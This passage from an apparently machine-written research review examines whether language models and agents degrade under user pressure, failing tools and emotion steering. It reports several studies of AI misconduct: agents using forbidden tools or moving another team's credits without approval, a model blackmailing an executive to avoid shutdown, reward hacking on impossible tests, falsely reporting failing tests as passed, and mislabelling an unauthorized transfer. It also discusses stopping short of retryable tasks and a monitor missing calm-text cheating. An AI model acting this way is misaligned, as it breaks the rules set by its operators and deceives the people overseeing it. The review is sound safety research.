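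Human participants rated 100 of the scenarios for realism, giving them an average of 4.10 out of 5. In a separate check of 50 conversations, the average human score and the judge model's score had a correlation of 0.84. Agreement was weaker when people and the judge picked from a list what a model had done wrong, at only 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Average scores ranged from 2.92 out of 5 for Mistral Large 3 to 4.66 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Robustness was the weakest category for 14 of the models, including the top three. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 4.88 on safety but 4.03 on robustness.

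Models that did well in one category tended to do well in the others. A single statistical factor accounted for 60.2% of the variation in scores across the 37 behaviors, and the next factor for only 7.8%. The first factor correlated at 0.72 with general capability. Petrova and Burden note that it might reflect a real common property, or just the fact that developers apply similar training to many behaviors at once.

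Such a factor describes differences between models, so it doesn't show that alignment is a single layer on top of the base model that pressure could strip away, making every behavior worse at once. Tall people tend to weigh more than short people, but losing weight doesn't make anyone shorter. Researchers would have to put the same model under increasing pressure to see whether its behaviors worsen together. Even if they did, that would show only general degradation, not reversion to the base model.

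### Giving up a correct answer

A model can also give way on a plain matter of fact. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, studied when it happens in eight models from eight developers, with reasoning switched off. Each model first answered a question without knowing the user's view. The user then pushed a particular answer in three more messages. When the question had a correct answer, the user pushed a wrong one.

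The researchers worded the user's push identically in all 13 versions of each conversation, but in 12 of them they preceded it with, for example, an appeal to authority or an expression of despair. In total, two judge models labeled 103,939 replies. The researchers also had people label 120 replies on which the judges agreed, and most raters chose the judges' label for 118 of them.

| Type of question | Conversations that ended with the model adopting the user's answer |
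|---|---|
| Easily checked fact | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzle where one clue rules out the user's answer | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzle where several clues are needed | 29.7% |
| Quantity that nobody knows | 8.0% |
| Contested policy | 13.1% |
| Personal choice | 77.0% |

The easy and hard puzzle questions came in pairs that used the same puzzle and clues, so the difference in results comes from how hard the user's answer was to check. On the hard questions, models gave way in 3.5% of conversations when they could reliably solve the puzzle, and in 35.5% when they couldn't. Most concessions on hard puzzles therefore came from models that had no reliable answer. Following a confident user in that situation may be unwise, but the model isn't losing a good behavior it had before. With reasoning set to maximum, neither of the two models tested adopted a wrong answer to any puzzle or algebra problem.

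In these conversations, 84% of the final concessions began at the first push. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that persistence mattered more when a simulated user responded to the model's latest argument instead of following a script. The user insisted on a false fact or a stereotype for up to 25 turns. A conversation counted as a collapse only if the model asserted the user's claim as a general truth in its own voice.

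| Model | False facts, by turn 5 | False facts, by turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The rates for false facts include between 2 and 8 questions out of 100 for each model where the model didn't give the correct fact even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, and a human rater agreed with its verdict on 88 of 100 sampled replies. With DeepSeek, 20% of conversations collapsed by turn 5 when the user followed a fixed script, compared with 50% when the user adapted, so a short scripted test can miss many of the collapses.

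The two studies appear to disagree about whether emotional appeals are especially effective. In *SPINE*, a model's position weakened after 44.3% of emotional messages, compared with 21.6% of plain objections. But the simulated user chose when to make an emotional appeal, and may have done so when the model's position was already weakening. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried every version on the same questions, which is a better test of wording. Adoption occurred in 13.2% of conversations with emotional introductions, 12.9% with fallacious arguments (including appeals to authority), and 15.0% with plain repetition.

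The evidence on false authority is also mixed. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that models switched to a wrong answer more often, and became more confident in it, when it was attributed to a more expert source. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), however, found that claims of authority during a conversation were less effective than a simple objection in three of four comparisons. Overall, the two models abandoned correct answers under pushback 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, but moved from a wrong answer to the correct one only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time.

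Changing an answer under pressure can be the right response. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) compared commercial models on arithmetic problems. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reworked the calculation and usually reached the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. A test that counts only changed answers would not distinguish these behaviors.

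### Base model or over-obliging assistant?

When a user objects, a base model might ignore the objection, repeat itself or continue the text with another question, while an over-obliging assistant would accept the objection and go on helping. Models that give way mostly reply like the over-obliging assistant. In the four *SPINE* models with readable reasoning, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the examined cases where the model gave way. In one conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan for a corrective note, but the reply left the note out.

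A model that gives in to a user can still show other trained behavior. In the study by Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, models offered crisis resources in 303 conversations about personal choices, and in 53 of those they also endorsed the choice the user was pushing.

If alignment training makes a model more willing to agree, then a model that agrees too much has too much trained helpfulness, and its behavior has moved further from the base model's rather than back toward it. This argument depends on the base model yielding less than the aligned one, which several studies have tested.

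Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared base models with their later checkpoints on multiple-choice questions. When the user objected without giving a reason or another answer, the three base models they could measure mostly kept their correct answers. Every later checkpoint gave up more correct answers than its base, even on questions where the two had been equally confident. The difference was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Base models, like the finished models, were influenced more by a claim presented with the original question when it came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable stranger.

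Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that finished models gave way to factual rebuttals less often than base models. Across three model families, base models abandoned correct answers at rates of 59–78%, compared with 43–68% for finished models. But other forms of sycophancy increased with training. Agreement with a user's opinions rose from about 72% to 92–94%, and a measure of social flattery rose from 41–53% to 74–87%.

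Some of this conflict probably comes from the form of the pushback. Both studies tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. In Yang, Zehr and colleagues' experiment, the model gave up 59% of its correct answers when the user rebutted it up to four times, more forcefully each time. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, it gave up no more than about 20% after a bare objection, but roughly half when the user named another answer. Base models are also hard to test in conversation. Yang, Zehr and colleagues had to filter out many malformed replies, and in *SPINE* the OLMo 3 base model collapsed on only 8% of the stereotype questions, largely because it kept repeating itself.

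Huang and Cai (2026) provide the most direct test of reversion in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, which covers 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models. They wrote the assistant's first answer themselves, so that every checkpoint started from the same position, and then measured how much the next answer changed under pressure from the user. Most models already yielded before alignment training, and that training then made them yield more or less, typically by about 11 percentage points.

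Some of the yielding in base models may come from assistant-style data. In OLMo 3 7B, yielding rose sharply when the later part of base training began to include instructions. But K2-Horizon yielded from its first public checkpoint.

Huang and Cai also tested whether a finished model yields on the same questions as its base. They scored how well an earlier checkpoint predicted this, beyond what its answers without pressure could already predict. A score of 0 means its responses to pressure added nothing, and 1 means a perfect prediction. Base models had a median score of 0.03, while checkpoints taken after preference optimization usually scored between 0.78 and 0.97. A finished model may therefore yield about as often as its base but on different questions, which is evidence against a return to the base model's behavior. The exceptions were five models trained with reinforcement learning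 directly from the base. Their base model scored between 0.33 and 0.94, so some of its pattern of yielding had survived.

These results concern disagreements over facts and moral judgments and may not apply to repeated harmful requests. Salmani and Lewis's share of safe replies at the 51st reply is close to the refusal rates in *SafeEvo* for models without alignment training, but the models, requests and scoring methods were different. Salmani and Lewis also recorded only whether each reply was safe, and they didn't test base models. A helpful, well-organized answer to a harmful request would suggest an assistant that had stopped refusing, but a safety label alone can't distinguish such an answer from a base model's continuation.

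## Do agents break rules when tasks fail and the stakes are raised?

A persistent user can get a language model to say something false or harmful. An agent, which is a language model that uses tools such as databases and email programs to carry out tasks, can also take harmful actions. Its task may keep failing while a manager demands results, and its instructions may forbid the only method that works. Studies since late 2025 suggest that a blocked task leads to rule-breaking more reliably than urgent language does, though models differ greatly.

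### A safe tool that always fails

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measures propensity, which is how often a model takes a harmful action available to it, rather than whether it is able to. Language models generated the 979 scenarios, and human reviewers checked them. The scenarios cover cybersecurity, biological threats, chemical threats and self-proliferation, in which an AI system copies itself or gathers resources and influence. All the tools were simulated, so a model needed no real hacking or laboratory skill to use the dangerous ones.

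At the start of a run, the agent receives a role, a task and a set of tools. One tool is meant to complete the task safely. Another completes it by harmful means, and the instructions name this tool, forbid its use and describe the damage it would do. The agent first has to look up the information that the safe tool requires. When it then calls the safe tool correctly, it gets an error message that attributes the failure to the system behind the tool rather than to the agent's call. The safe tool fails every time the agent tries it.

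The agent has up to 12 turns to send messages or call tools. If it gives up or runs out of turns, it receives a message urging it to finish the task and then has up to 12 more turns. There are 12 of these messages, each more forceful than the last, from senders ranging from automated systems to senior executives. Each run uses one of six kinds of pressure. The last column shows the share of runs in which the agent used the forbidden tool, averaged over 12 models.

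| Kind of pressure | What the messages describe | Runs with forbidden tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Deadlines that shrink from months to minutes | 46.4% |
| Money | Losses that grow until the company is nearly bankrupt | 49.0% |
| Resource deprivation | Less computing power, memory and reliable data | 48.2% |
| Power | More influence and authority for the agent | 42.8% |
| Self-preservation | Threats to restrict or replace the agent | 45.3% |
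| Being unobserved | Less monitoring and a lower chance of being caught | 48.2% |

A run ends in failure as soon as the agent uses the forbidden tool, and otherwise ends after all twelve messages. The average failure rate was 46.9%, compared with 18.6% before the first pressure message. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest rates, about 2.2% before the messages and 10.5% by the end. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest final rate, 79.0%, but it had already used the forbidden tool in 37.1% of runs before any pressure.

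When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools, the models correctly said no in over 99% of cases on average. Ignorance of the rule therefore can't explain most of the failures, although a direct question draws a model's attention to the rule in a way the task does not.

### More pressure or more chances?

The rise from 18.6% to 46.9% may not be due to pressure alone, because the second score also covers a longer test. The first covers one round of up to 12 turns, while the second covers up to 13 rounds and 156 turns, with the safe tool failing throughout. An agent that declines to use the forbidden tool, or even abandons the task, has to decline again in every later round.

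Suppose that an agent has a 5% chance of using the forbidden tool in each round, whatever the messages say. Its chance of getting through all 13 rounds without using it is 0.95^13, or about 51%, so its final score would be

1 − 0.95^13 ≈ 49%.

The score would rise from 5% to 49% with no effect of pressure at all.

The same calculation with each model's own starting rate gives mixed results. GPT-4o used the forbidden tool in 4.7% of runs before the messages. Thirteen rounds at that rate would give a score of 46.5%, close to the 46.1% that Sehwag and colleagues measured. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, a starting rate of 3.7% would give 39%, but the measured score was 77.8%. The other ten models scored lower than a constant rate would predict. The prediction for o3, for example, is 25%, more than twice its actual score.

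Some scenarios are probably more tempting than others. Runs of the tempting scenarios end early, which leaves mostly runs in which the agent would have kept refusing anyway. Assuming a constant chance of a violation therefore overestimates how many violations repetition alone would produce, so these ten results don't mean that pressure made the models safer.

Sehwag and colleagues also report how each model's failures were distributed over the rounds. Multiplying each round's share of failures by the final score, then dividing by the share of runs still going, gives the approximate chance of failure in that round, shown below.

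| Model | Before pressure | After message 1 | After message 2 | After message 4 | After message 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.1% | 3.7% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.9% | 10.7% | 2.0% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 28.3% | 29.3% | 19.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 33.9% | 25.9% | 10.0% | 0.4% |

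The chance of failure rose after the first message in six of the twelve models, though only barely in Claude Sonnet 4. The runs most prone to failure had already ended by then, which would tend to lower the rate. Gemini 2.0 Flash became more than seven times as likely to use the forbidden tool, so having more chances to fail can't fully explain its score.

However, the first message is also the mildest. At the lowest intensity, a deadline is more than six months away. By the time the agent receives the first message, it has usually spent a round with a broken tool, or has tried to give up and been told to carry on. Either of these could have caused the difference, regardless of the message's wording about deadlines or money.

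In all twelve models, the chance of failure was lower after the last message than after the first. Stronger pressure could still have had an effect, since the runs that lasted longest were the most resistant. GPT-4o's chance of failure rose from about 2% after the second and third messages to about 6% after the sixth, possibly because the pressure increased. But the benchmark doesn't include 13-round runs with neutral messages, so its results can't show how much the pressure added to the chance of failure.

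The similar averages for the six kinds of pressure are also ambiguous. Sehwag and colleagues take them as a sign that all six exploit a general weakness in how models make decisions. The averages would also be similar if most of the effect came from two things the six conditions share, a tool that keeps failing and another chance to use the forbidden one.

Their experiment with tool names avoids this problem because it gives the agent the same number of chances under either name. They replaced alarming names with harmless ones, so that "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access", for example, became "enable_direct_log_access_mode". The tool did the same thing, and the instructions still forbade it and described the same damage. o4-mini's final score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. In the breakdown by round, most of this increase appears before the first pressure message, when o4-mini used the harmlessly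 named tool in about 33% of runs, compared with 7.8% for the alarming name. Changing the name had a larger effect than all twelve messages did under the original name.

### Failure without a demanding boss

An agent may overstep its authority even when nobody pressures it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 scenarios that each give an agent six tools, any of which can complete the task. Three are ordinary, and three have far more authority than the task needs. For example, to change an employee's manager, the agent can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database, which bypasses the usual checks. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as scheduled maintenance, but a second call works.

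Agents used the powerful tools more readily as failures accumulated. GPT-5.2 turned to one too early in 53 scenarios, 5 of them before trying any ordinary tool, 13 after trying one and 35 after trying two. Allowing for the runs that had already ended, the chance rose from about 1% before any ordinary tool to at least 2.4% after one and at least 6.7% after two.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios and added a control in which every tool worked the first time. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios without failures and 70.4% with them. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 6.1% and 87.7%. The runs with failures lasted up to five turns, which gave the models more chances to use a powerful tool, but five chances at the no-failure rates would give only about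 34% and 27%. Failure itself therefore made these two models more likely to use a powerful tool.

Other models reacted differently. Llama 3.1 8B used a powerful tool in 12.9% of scenarios whether or not the ordinary ones failed. After an error it often called a tool that didn't exist, which looks more like a breakdown than a shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the problem. It used a powerful tool in only 7.9% of scenarios, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks, although retrying any of the ordinary tools would have worked. (Parkinson and colleagues ran the control without failures only on the three small models, so the size of the effect in larger ones is unknown.)

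In the basic version of this test, no rule forbids the powerful tools, so an agent that uses one is careless but not disobedient. Parkinson and colleagues also told agents to use the minimum permissions necessary and to retry tools at the same level first. GPT-5.2's use of powerful tools fell from 16.0% to 4.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 7.9% to 2.0%, and it completed more tasks because the instruction encouraged it to retry. Qwen3-30B-A3B still used a powerful tool in 74.4% of scenarios, mostly after trying all three ordinary ones, so the instruction mainly delayed the behavior in this model.

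### Blocked routes and high stakes

PropensityBench combines repeated failure with rising stakes. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, varied the two factors separately and used newer models. They built seven realistic office tasks for agents that work through the command line. Each task can be completed by an official procedure or by a shortcut that policy normally forbids. In one, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget has run short, and the agent can take credits from another team without the required approval. The instructions don't mention the shortcut, so the agent must find it in the files and tools.

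Ten models each attempted every version of each task three times. There were eight versions, with 210 runs per version. In the basic version, the agents took the forbidden shortcut in 4 runs. They took the shortcut in 37 runs when the official procedure was blocked.

| Change to the task | Compared with | Change in use of the shortcut (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Official procedure blocked | Basic version | +15.7 |
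| Shortcut permitted | Basic version | +6.2 |
| Rules about the shortcut made vague | Basic version | +4.8 |
| Success described as critical | Basic version | 0.0 |
| Existential language added | Success described as critical | −0.5 |
| Permitted shortcut made useless | Permitted shortcut that works | −7.6 |

Raising the stakes made no difference to whether agents broke rules, but the researchers tested this only with the official procedure open. Agents completed 98.9% of the tasks in those versions, so they had little reason to cheat however important the task was. The experiment therefore shows that urgent language alone doesn't lead these models to break rules, but not whether it has an effect when the official procedure is blocked.

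The agents stayed within the rules in 173 of 210 runs even when the official procedure was blocked. Across all versions, they took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those 86. Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. When the budget task was blocked, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported how much was missing and left the task unfinished. These rates are much lower than those in PropensityBench, but the tasks differ too much for the comparison to show that newer models are safer.

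The agents usually tried the official procedure before taking a shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records and confirmed 83 cases in which an agent took a shortcut to try to complete the task. In 74 of them, the agent had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened a document stating the relevant limits. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an approved way to report that they were blocked.

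### Trading rules for success

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, argue that pressure can build up from the task itself, without threats or a malicious user. They call this agentic pressure and describe three sources: shortages of resources such as time or money, tool failures or rules that block the normal route, and users who plead or insist the matter is urgent.

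They adapted three existing benchmarks, for travel planning, using websites and calling software tools, and added a medical scenario. In the high-pressure tasks, a rule conflicts with the user's goal. In one, the user urgently needs to reach Tokyo by 9:00, but the agent may not book flights and the fastest train arrives five hours late. Some tasks are impossible within the rules, and the agent should explain why and decline. The table shows the average share of applicable rules that agents followed and the share of tasks they succeeded at.

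| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Success, low pressure | Success, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |

All five models followed fewer rules under high pressure. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents strategically give up safety to get the task done. GPT-4o's results fit this conclusion, since its success rate rose by 8.1 points while its rule-following fell by 16.6. Llama's success rate also rose slightly, but the other three models did worse on both measures. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest increase in rule-breaking and completed fewer tasks, so if it was giving up safety to get tasks done, the strategy didn't work.

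The success rate is also an awkward measure of this trade. It counts a well-explained refusal of an impossible task as a success, so a higher rate need not come from breaking rules. The high-pressure tasks combine an urgent request with a rule that blocks it, so the table can't show which of the two mattered. Jiang and Tang describe an agent that declined when it faced the same obstacle without the urgent wording, but they don't give counts for this comparison.

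Most of the remedies tested had limited effects. Repeating the safety rules prominently raised Qwen3-32B's rule-following under high pressure from 32.8% to 40.9%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 54.5% to 51.1%. Asking GPT-4o to check its own plan for violations before acting resulted in 52.9% rule-following, also slightly below its 54.5% baseline. Having a verifier check the plan separately improved results by only 3.2% in preliminary tests.

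Jiang and Tang's fourth remedy, pressure isolation, separates the system's planner from the urgent messages and failing tools. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 55.8% of the rules under high pressure, up from 46.8%, and succeeded slightly more often. GPT-4o improved only from 54.5% to 56.1%. Jiang and Tang take these results as confirmation that the violations come from perceiving pressure and not from the difficulty of the task. But even with isolation, Gemini's rule-following fell by 12.5 points between low and high pressure, more than half of the original drop, and GPT-4o's fell by 14.6. Unless the isolation was incomplete, something other than exposure to the pressure must explain much of the decline.

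In September 2026, a follow-up turned the idea into a formal model. Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, suppose that an agent chooses the action a with the lowest cost, where

cost(a) = P × (chance that a fails) + λ × (1 if a breaks a rule, otherwise 0).

P is the pressure. It rises with the work left to do and the urgency of the request, and falls when more resources remain. λ is the penalty the agent attaches to breaking a rule.

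Suppose that λ is 1, P is 2, and a forbidden shortcut is certain to work. The shortcut carries a penalty of 1. If the permitted method has a 10% chance of failing, its expected penalty is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so the agent follows the rule. Doubling the pressure raises this penalty only to 0.4, so the agent still follows the rule. If P stays at 2 but the permitted method has a 90% chance of failing, its expected penalty is 1.8, and the agent takes the shortcut.

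Under this model, high stakes matter little while a permitted method works, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found. Stakes would matter more once the permitted method is likely to fail, a combination they didn't test. Jiang and colleagues state that an agent breaks the rule once P exceeds λ, but by their own formula that is true only if the permitted method is certain to fail and the shortcut is certain to work.

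The equations are presented as conceptual, not as a way to calculate what a particular agent will do. The model assumes that agents weigh success against rules, so it can't be evidence that they do. The follow-up's results table repeats the figures from March, so it adds no independent support.

### What agents give as their reasons

Agents that break a rule often explain why. Sehwag and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort these explanations into four overlapping groups. Most commonly, agents said they needed the forbidden tool to complete the task. They also cited pressure, argued that the benefits outweighed the risks, or, much less often, claimed to be acting for the good of the organization. In the Tokyo example, the agent searched for trains, confirmed that none would arrive in time, and wrote that it "must prioritize the user's arrival and book a flight as an exception".

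Jiang and Tang scored such reasoning from 0 to 5 for how clearly the agent recognized the rule and then argued for overriding it. GPT-4o averaged 4.6 and Qwen3-8B only 1.6. They conclude that smaller models mostly lose track of the rules, while more capable ones use their reasoning to justify breaking them, which makes the decline worse. The evidence for the claim about more capable models is thin. Llama 3 70B scored 3.5, higher than either Qwen model, but its rule-following fell the least. GPT-4o was also the judge, and Jiang and Tang acknowledge that it may give higher scores to reasoning like its own.

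An agent's written justification may not reflect why it acted. An agent that cites a deadline might have broken the rule without one. Some of the agents' reports in *Instrumental Choices* were false, such as Gemini 3 Flash's description of an unauthorized transfer as a "finance-approved credit transfer". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't treat such statements as proof of deliberate deception, since a model can misreport its work by mistake.

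*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gave 12 models multi-step tasks in which success depended on meeting a performance target. The rate at which models violated ethical, legal or safety constraints ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and most models did so in at least a quarter of cases. In a substantial number of the cases with violations, the same model later judged its own conduct unethical. As with the direct questions in PropensityBench, a model's ability to identify the right action poorly predicted whether it would take it.

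### Reversion or goal pursuit?

Rule-breaking under these conditions is degradation, but it could have two different causes. The effect of alignment training might weaken, so that the agent falls back on tendencies from its base training. Or the agent might break rules to finish the task because later training rewarded finishing tasks.

The organized behavior of agents that break rules suggests that they are pursuing a goal. They usually still plan, call tools correctly, try the permitted method first and explain their choice in terms of the user's goal. They also take shortcuts less often when the shortcuts wouldn't help. If reinforcement learning rewards finished tasks but seldom rewards stopping to report a problem, an agent could learn to work around whatever blocks a task. On this view, the agent always tended to follow rules only while it could succeed within them, and tests without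 pressure never revealed this tendency.

The behavior of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is compatible with this account. Both often stop and report a problem when the permitted method fails, so capable agents can respond to failure without breaking rules. Training may have taught them to accept an unfinished task, but their developers don't publish enough about it to confirm this.

The case for reversion rests mainly on Kutasov and colleagues' suggestion that Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail because they treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. PropensityBench resembles such a story, with a forbidden tool, a warning of disaster and increasingly desperate messages from executives. Raw training text also contains many people who break rules under a deadline and then justify it. The effect of harmless tool names also fits this account. If alignment training mainly taught a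 model to avoid actions that sound dangerous, the model could fall back on tendencies from before that training when a tool's name sounds harmless.

As with the blackmail, though, these tendencies may have persisted rather than returned. None of these studies gave the same tasks to a base model or any other earlier checkpoint.

The present evidence favors goal pursuit over reversion to base-model behavior, because the rate of rule-breaking depends strongly on whether the permitted method works and whether the shortcut would help. A base model imitating a dramatic story should respond at least as strongly to high stakes, which had no effect in *Instrumental Choices*. Comparing training checkpoints would provide stronger evidence. If reinforcement learning taught agents to put completion ahead of rules, checkpoints from after it should break more rules on blocked tasks than those from just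 before it. If the cause is reversion, the finished model should break rules on the same tasks and in the same ways as its base model.

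## What changes inside a model under pressure?

Because an agent's stated reasons can be misleading, researchers have begun to look at models' internal activity as tasks go wrong. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found patterns in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions such as desperation and calm. Strengthening or weakening these patterns changed how often the model cheated or resorted to blackmail. The researchers call behavior driven by these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that it doesn't imply the model feels anything.

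### Finding and steering an emotion

The researchers began with 171 words for emotions. For each word, Claude wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, starting from the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then calculated

emotion vector = average activity for that emotion's stories − average activity across all the emotions.

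Each emotion vector is a direction in the model's activity, like the refusal direction or the Assistant Axis. To make the vectors more specific, the researchers removed the main patterns that appear in emotionally neutral text.

Several checks suggested that the vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one, two versions of a cheerful user message differed only in the dose of Tylenol the user reported taking, 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. The "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, which is life-threatening.

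To find out whether the vectors affect behavior, the researchers used steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activity as it runs:

h ← h + s × n × v.

Here h is the activity at one layer, v is the emotion vector scaled to length one, n is the average size of the activity at that layer, and s is the strength. A negative s pushes the model away from the emotion.

In one test, Claude chose between pairs of 64 activities, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Steering with "blissful" at a strength of 0.5 while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time over another would then be chosen about 77% of the time. Steering with "hostile" lowered the rating by 303 points.

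### Impossible code and a threat of shutdown

In the first of two case studies, Claude received programming tasks whose tests could be passed with a trick but not with an honest solution. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* describes a task in which Claude had to add up lists of numbers within an unrealistically short time limit. The "desperate" vector became more active as attempts failed. Claude then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests without solving the general problem. For example, if the numbers in every list were evenly spaced, a program could calculate the total from the first and last numbers and the list's length, but it would give wrong answers for other lists. Exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored is called reward hacking.

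In the second experiment, Claude worked as an email assistant at a company. It learned from the emails that the company was about to shut it down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. The "desperate" vector spiked as Claude weighed its options and decided on blackmail, then returned to its usual level when Claude went back to ordinary emails. This experiment used an earlier, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

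*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering toward desperation raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72% and reward hacking from 5% to 70%. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) gives the same figures for blackmail but attributes the rise to strengthening "desperate" and weakening "calm" together. It also reports that steering in the opposite direction reduced blackmail to 0%.

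A model steered toward desperation could cheat without showing distress in its text, and The Decoder reports that its reasoning sometimes remained methodical and calm. When the researchers weakened "calm" instead, the model's output included outbursts in capital letters and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. A monitor that reads only the model's text might therefore catch the second case and miss the first.

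Stronger steering didn't always produce more of the same behavior. Moderate steering toward "angry" led to more blackmail, but with strong steering, Claude told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

### Failure as a signal in other models

In these experiments, researchers push a model's activity further than it might move by itself. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) also measured how far the activity moves without steering in *Breaking Bad*. They built a "task badness" vector from stories in which 50 tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering lost data, went well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating, and their writers avoided emotional words.

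Qwen3.6-27B was given a programming task with contradictory tests and told not to change them. Any edit to the tests counted as cheating. Over the ten turns before the model cheated, its activity along the vector rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activity's total size. In runs where it didn't cheat, the rise was only 0.2 percentage points. But 73% of the runs without cheating reached, at some point, the level at which other runs began cheating. Cheating was more likely after a rise, but no particular level triggered it.

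The researchers then subtracted different vectors at a strength of 0.25, on a task where the model normally cheated in 97% of runs.

| Vector subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Task badness | 39% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Difficult task, but making progress | 77% |
| Impossible task | 80% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |

Subtracting a random vector did not change the cheating rate, but subtracting nostalgia, which has no obvious connection with cheating, lowered it by 14 points. Part of the effect of subtracting desperation may therefore not be specific to desperation. The natural rise in desperation before cheating was only about a tenth of the strength used for steering, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues conclude that this rise probably accounts for only part of the cheating that occurs without steering.

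At a strength of 0.5, subtracting task badness stopped all the cheating, but only by making the model misread its results. In 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed. An evaluation that counted only edited tests would have scored this as a complete success.

The pattern was less consistent in two other models. Subtracting the task-badness vector reduced cheating by GPT-OSS-20B from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it didn't increase cheating, and the vector was as active in honest failures as in runs with cheating. In Gemma 4 31B, steering changed the rate of cheating on the contradictory tests in both directions, but it had no effect on a business task whose instructions didn't make clear whether copying a competitor's work was allowed.

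Jhaveri and colleagues tested pressure without steering by having a user repeatedly reject Gemma 3 27B's answers. The model showed more frustration on several measures, and its rate of reading an answer key rose by 38 points. The history of rejection alone can't explain this behavior, although repeated failure does give a model more reason to look at the key, whatever its internal state. Fine-tuning the model on its own solutions reduced both frustration and rule-breaking, even with an identical history of rejection. The researchers call these results preliminary and note that natural states are generally weaker than steered ones.

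In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a non-emotional signal in Qwen3-8B, a direction that tracks whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. They derived it from a game in which a model guesses a hidden rule and learns only whether each guess was right. Steering Qwen toward the low-success end of this direction made it reconsider its mathematical reasoning more often, which is a sensible response to a failing approach. The direction had almost no overlap with task badness, so a model may track failure in several ways.

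### When calm makes things worse

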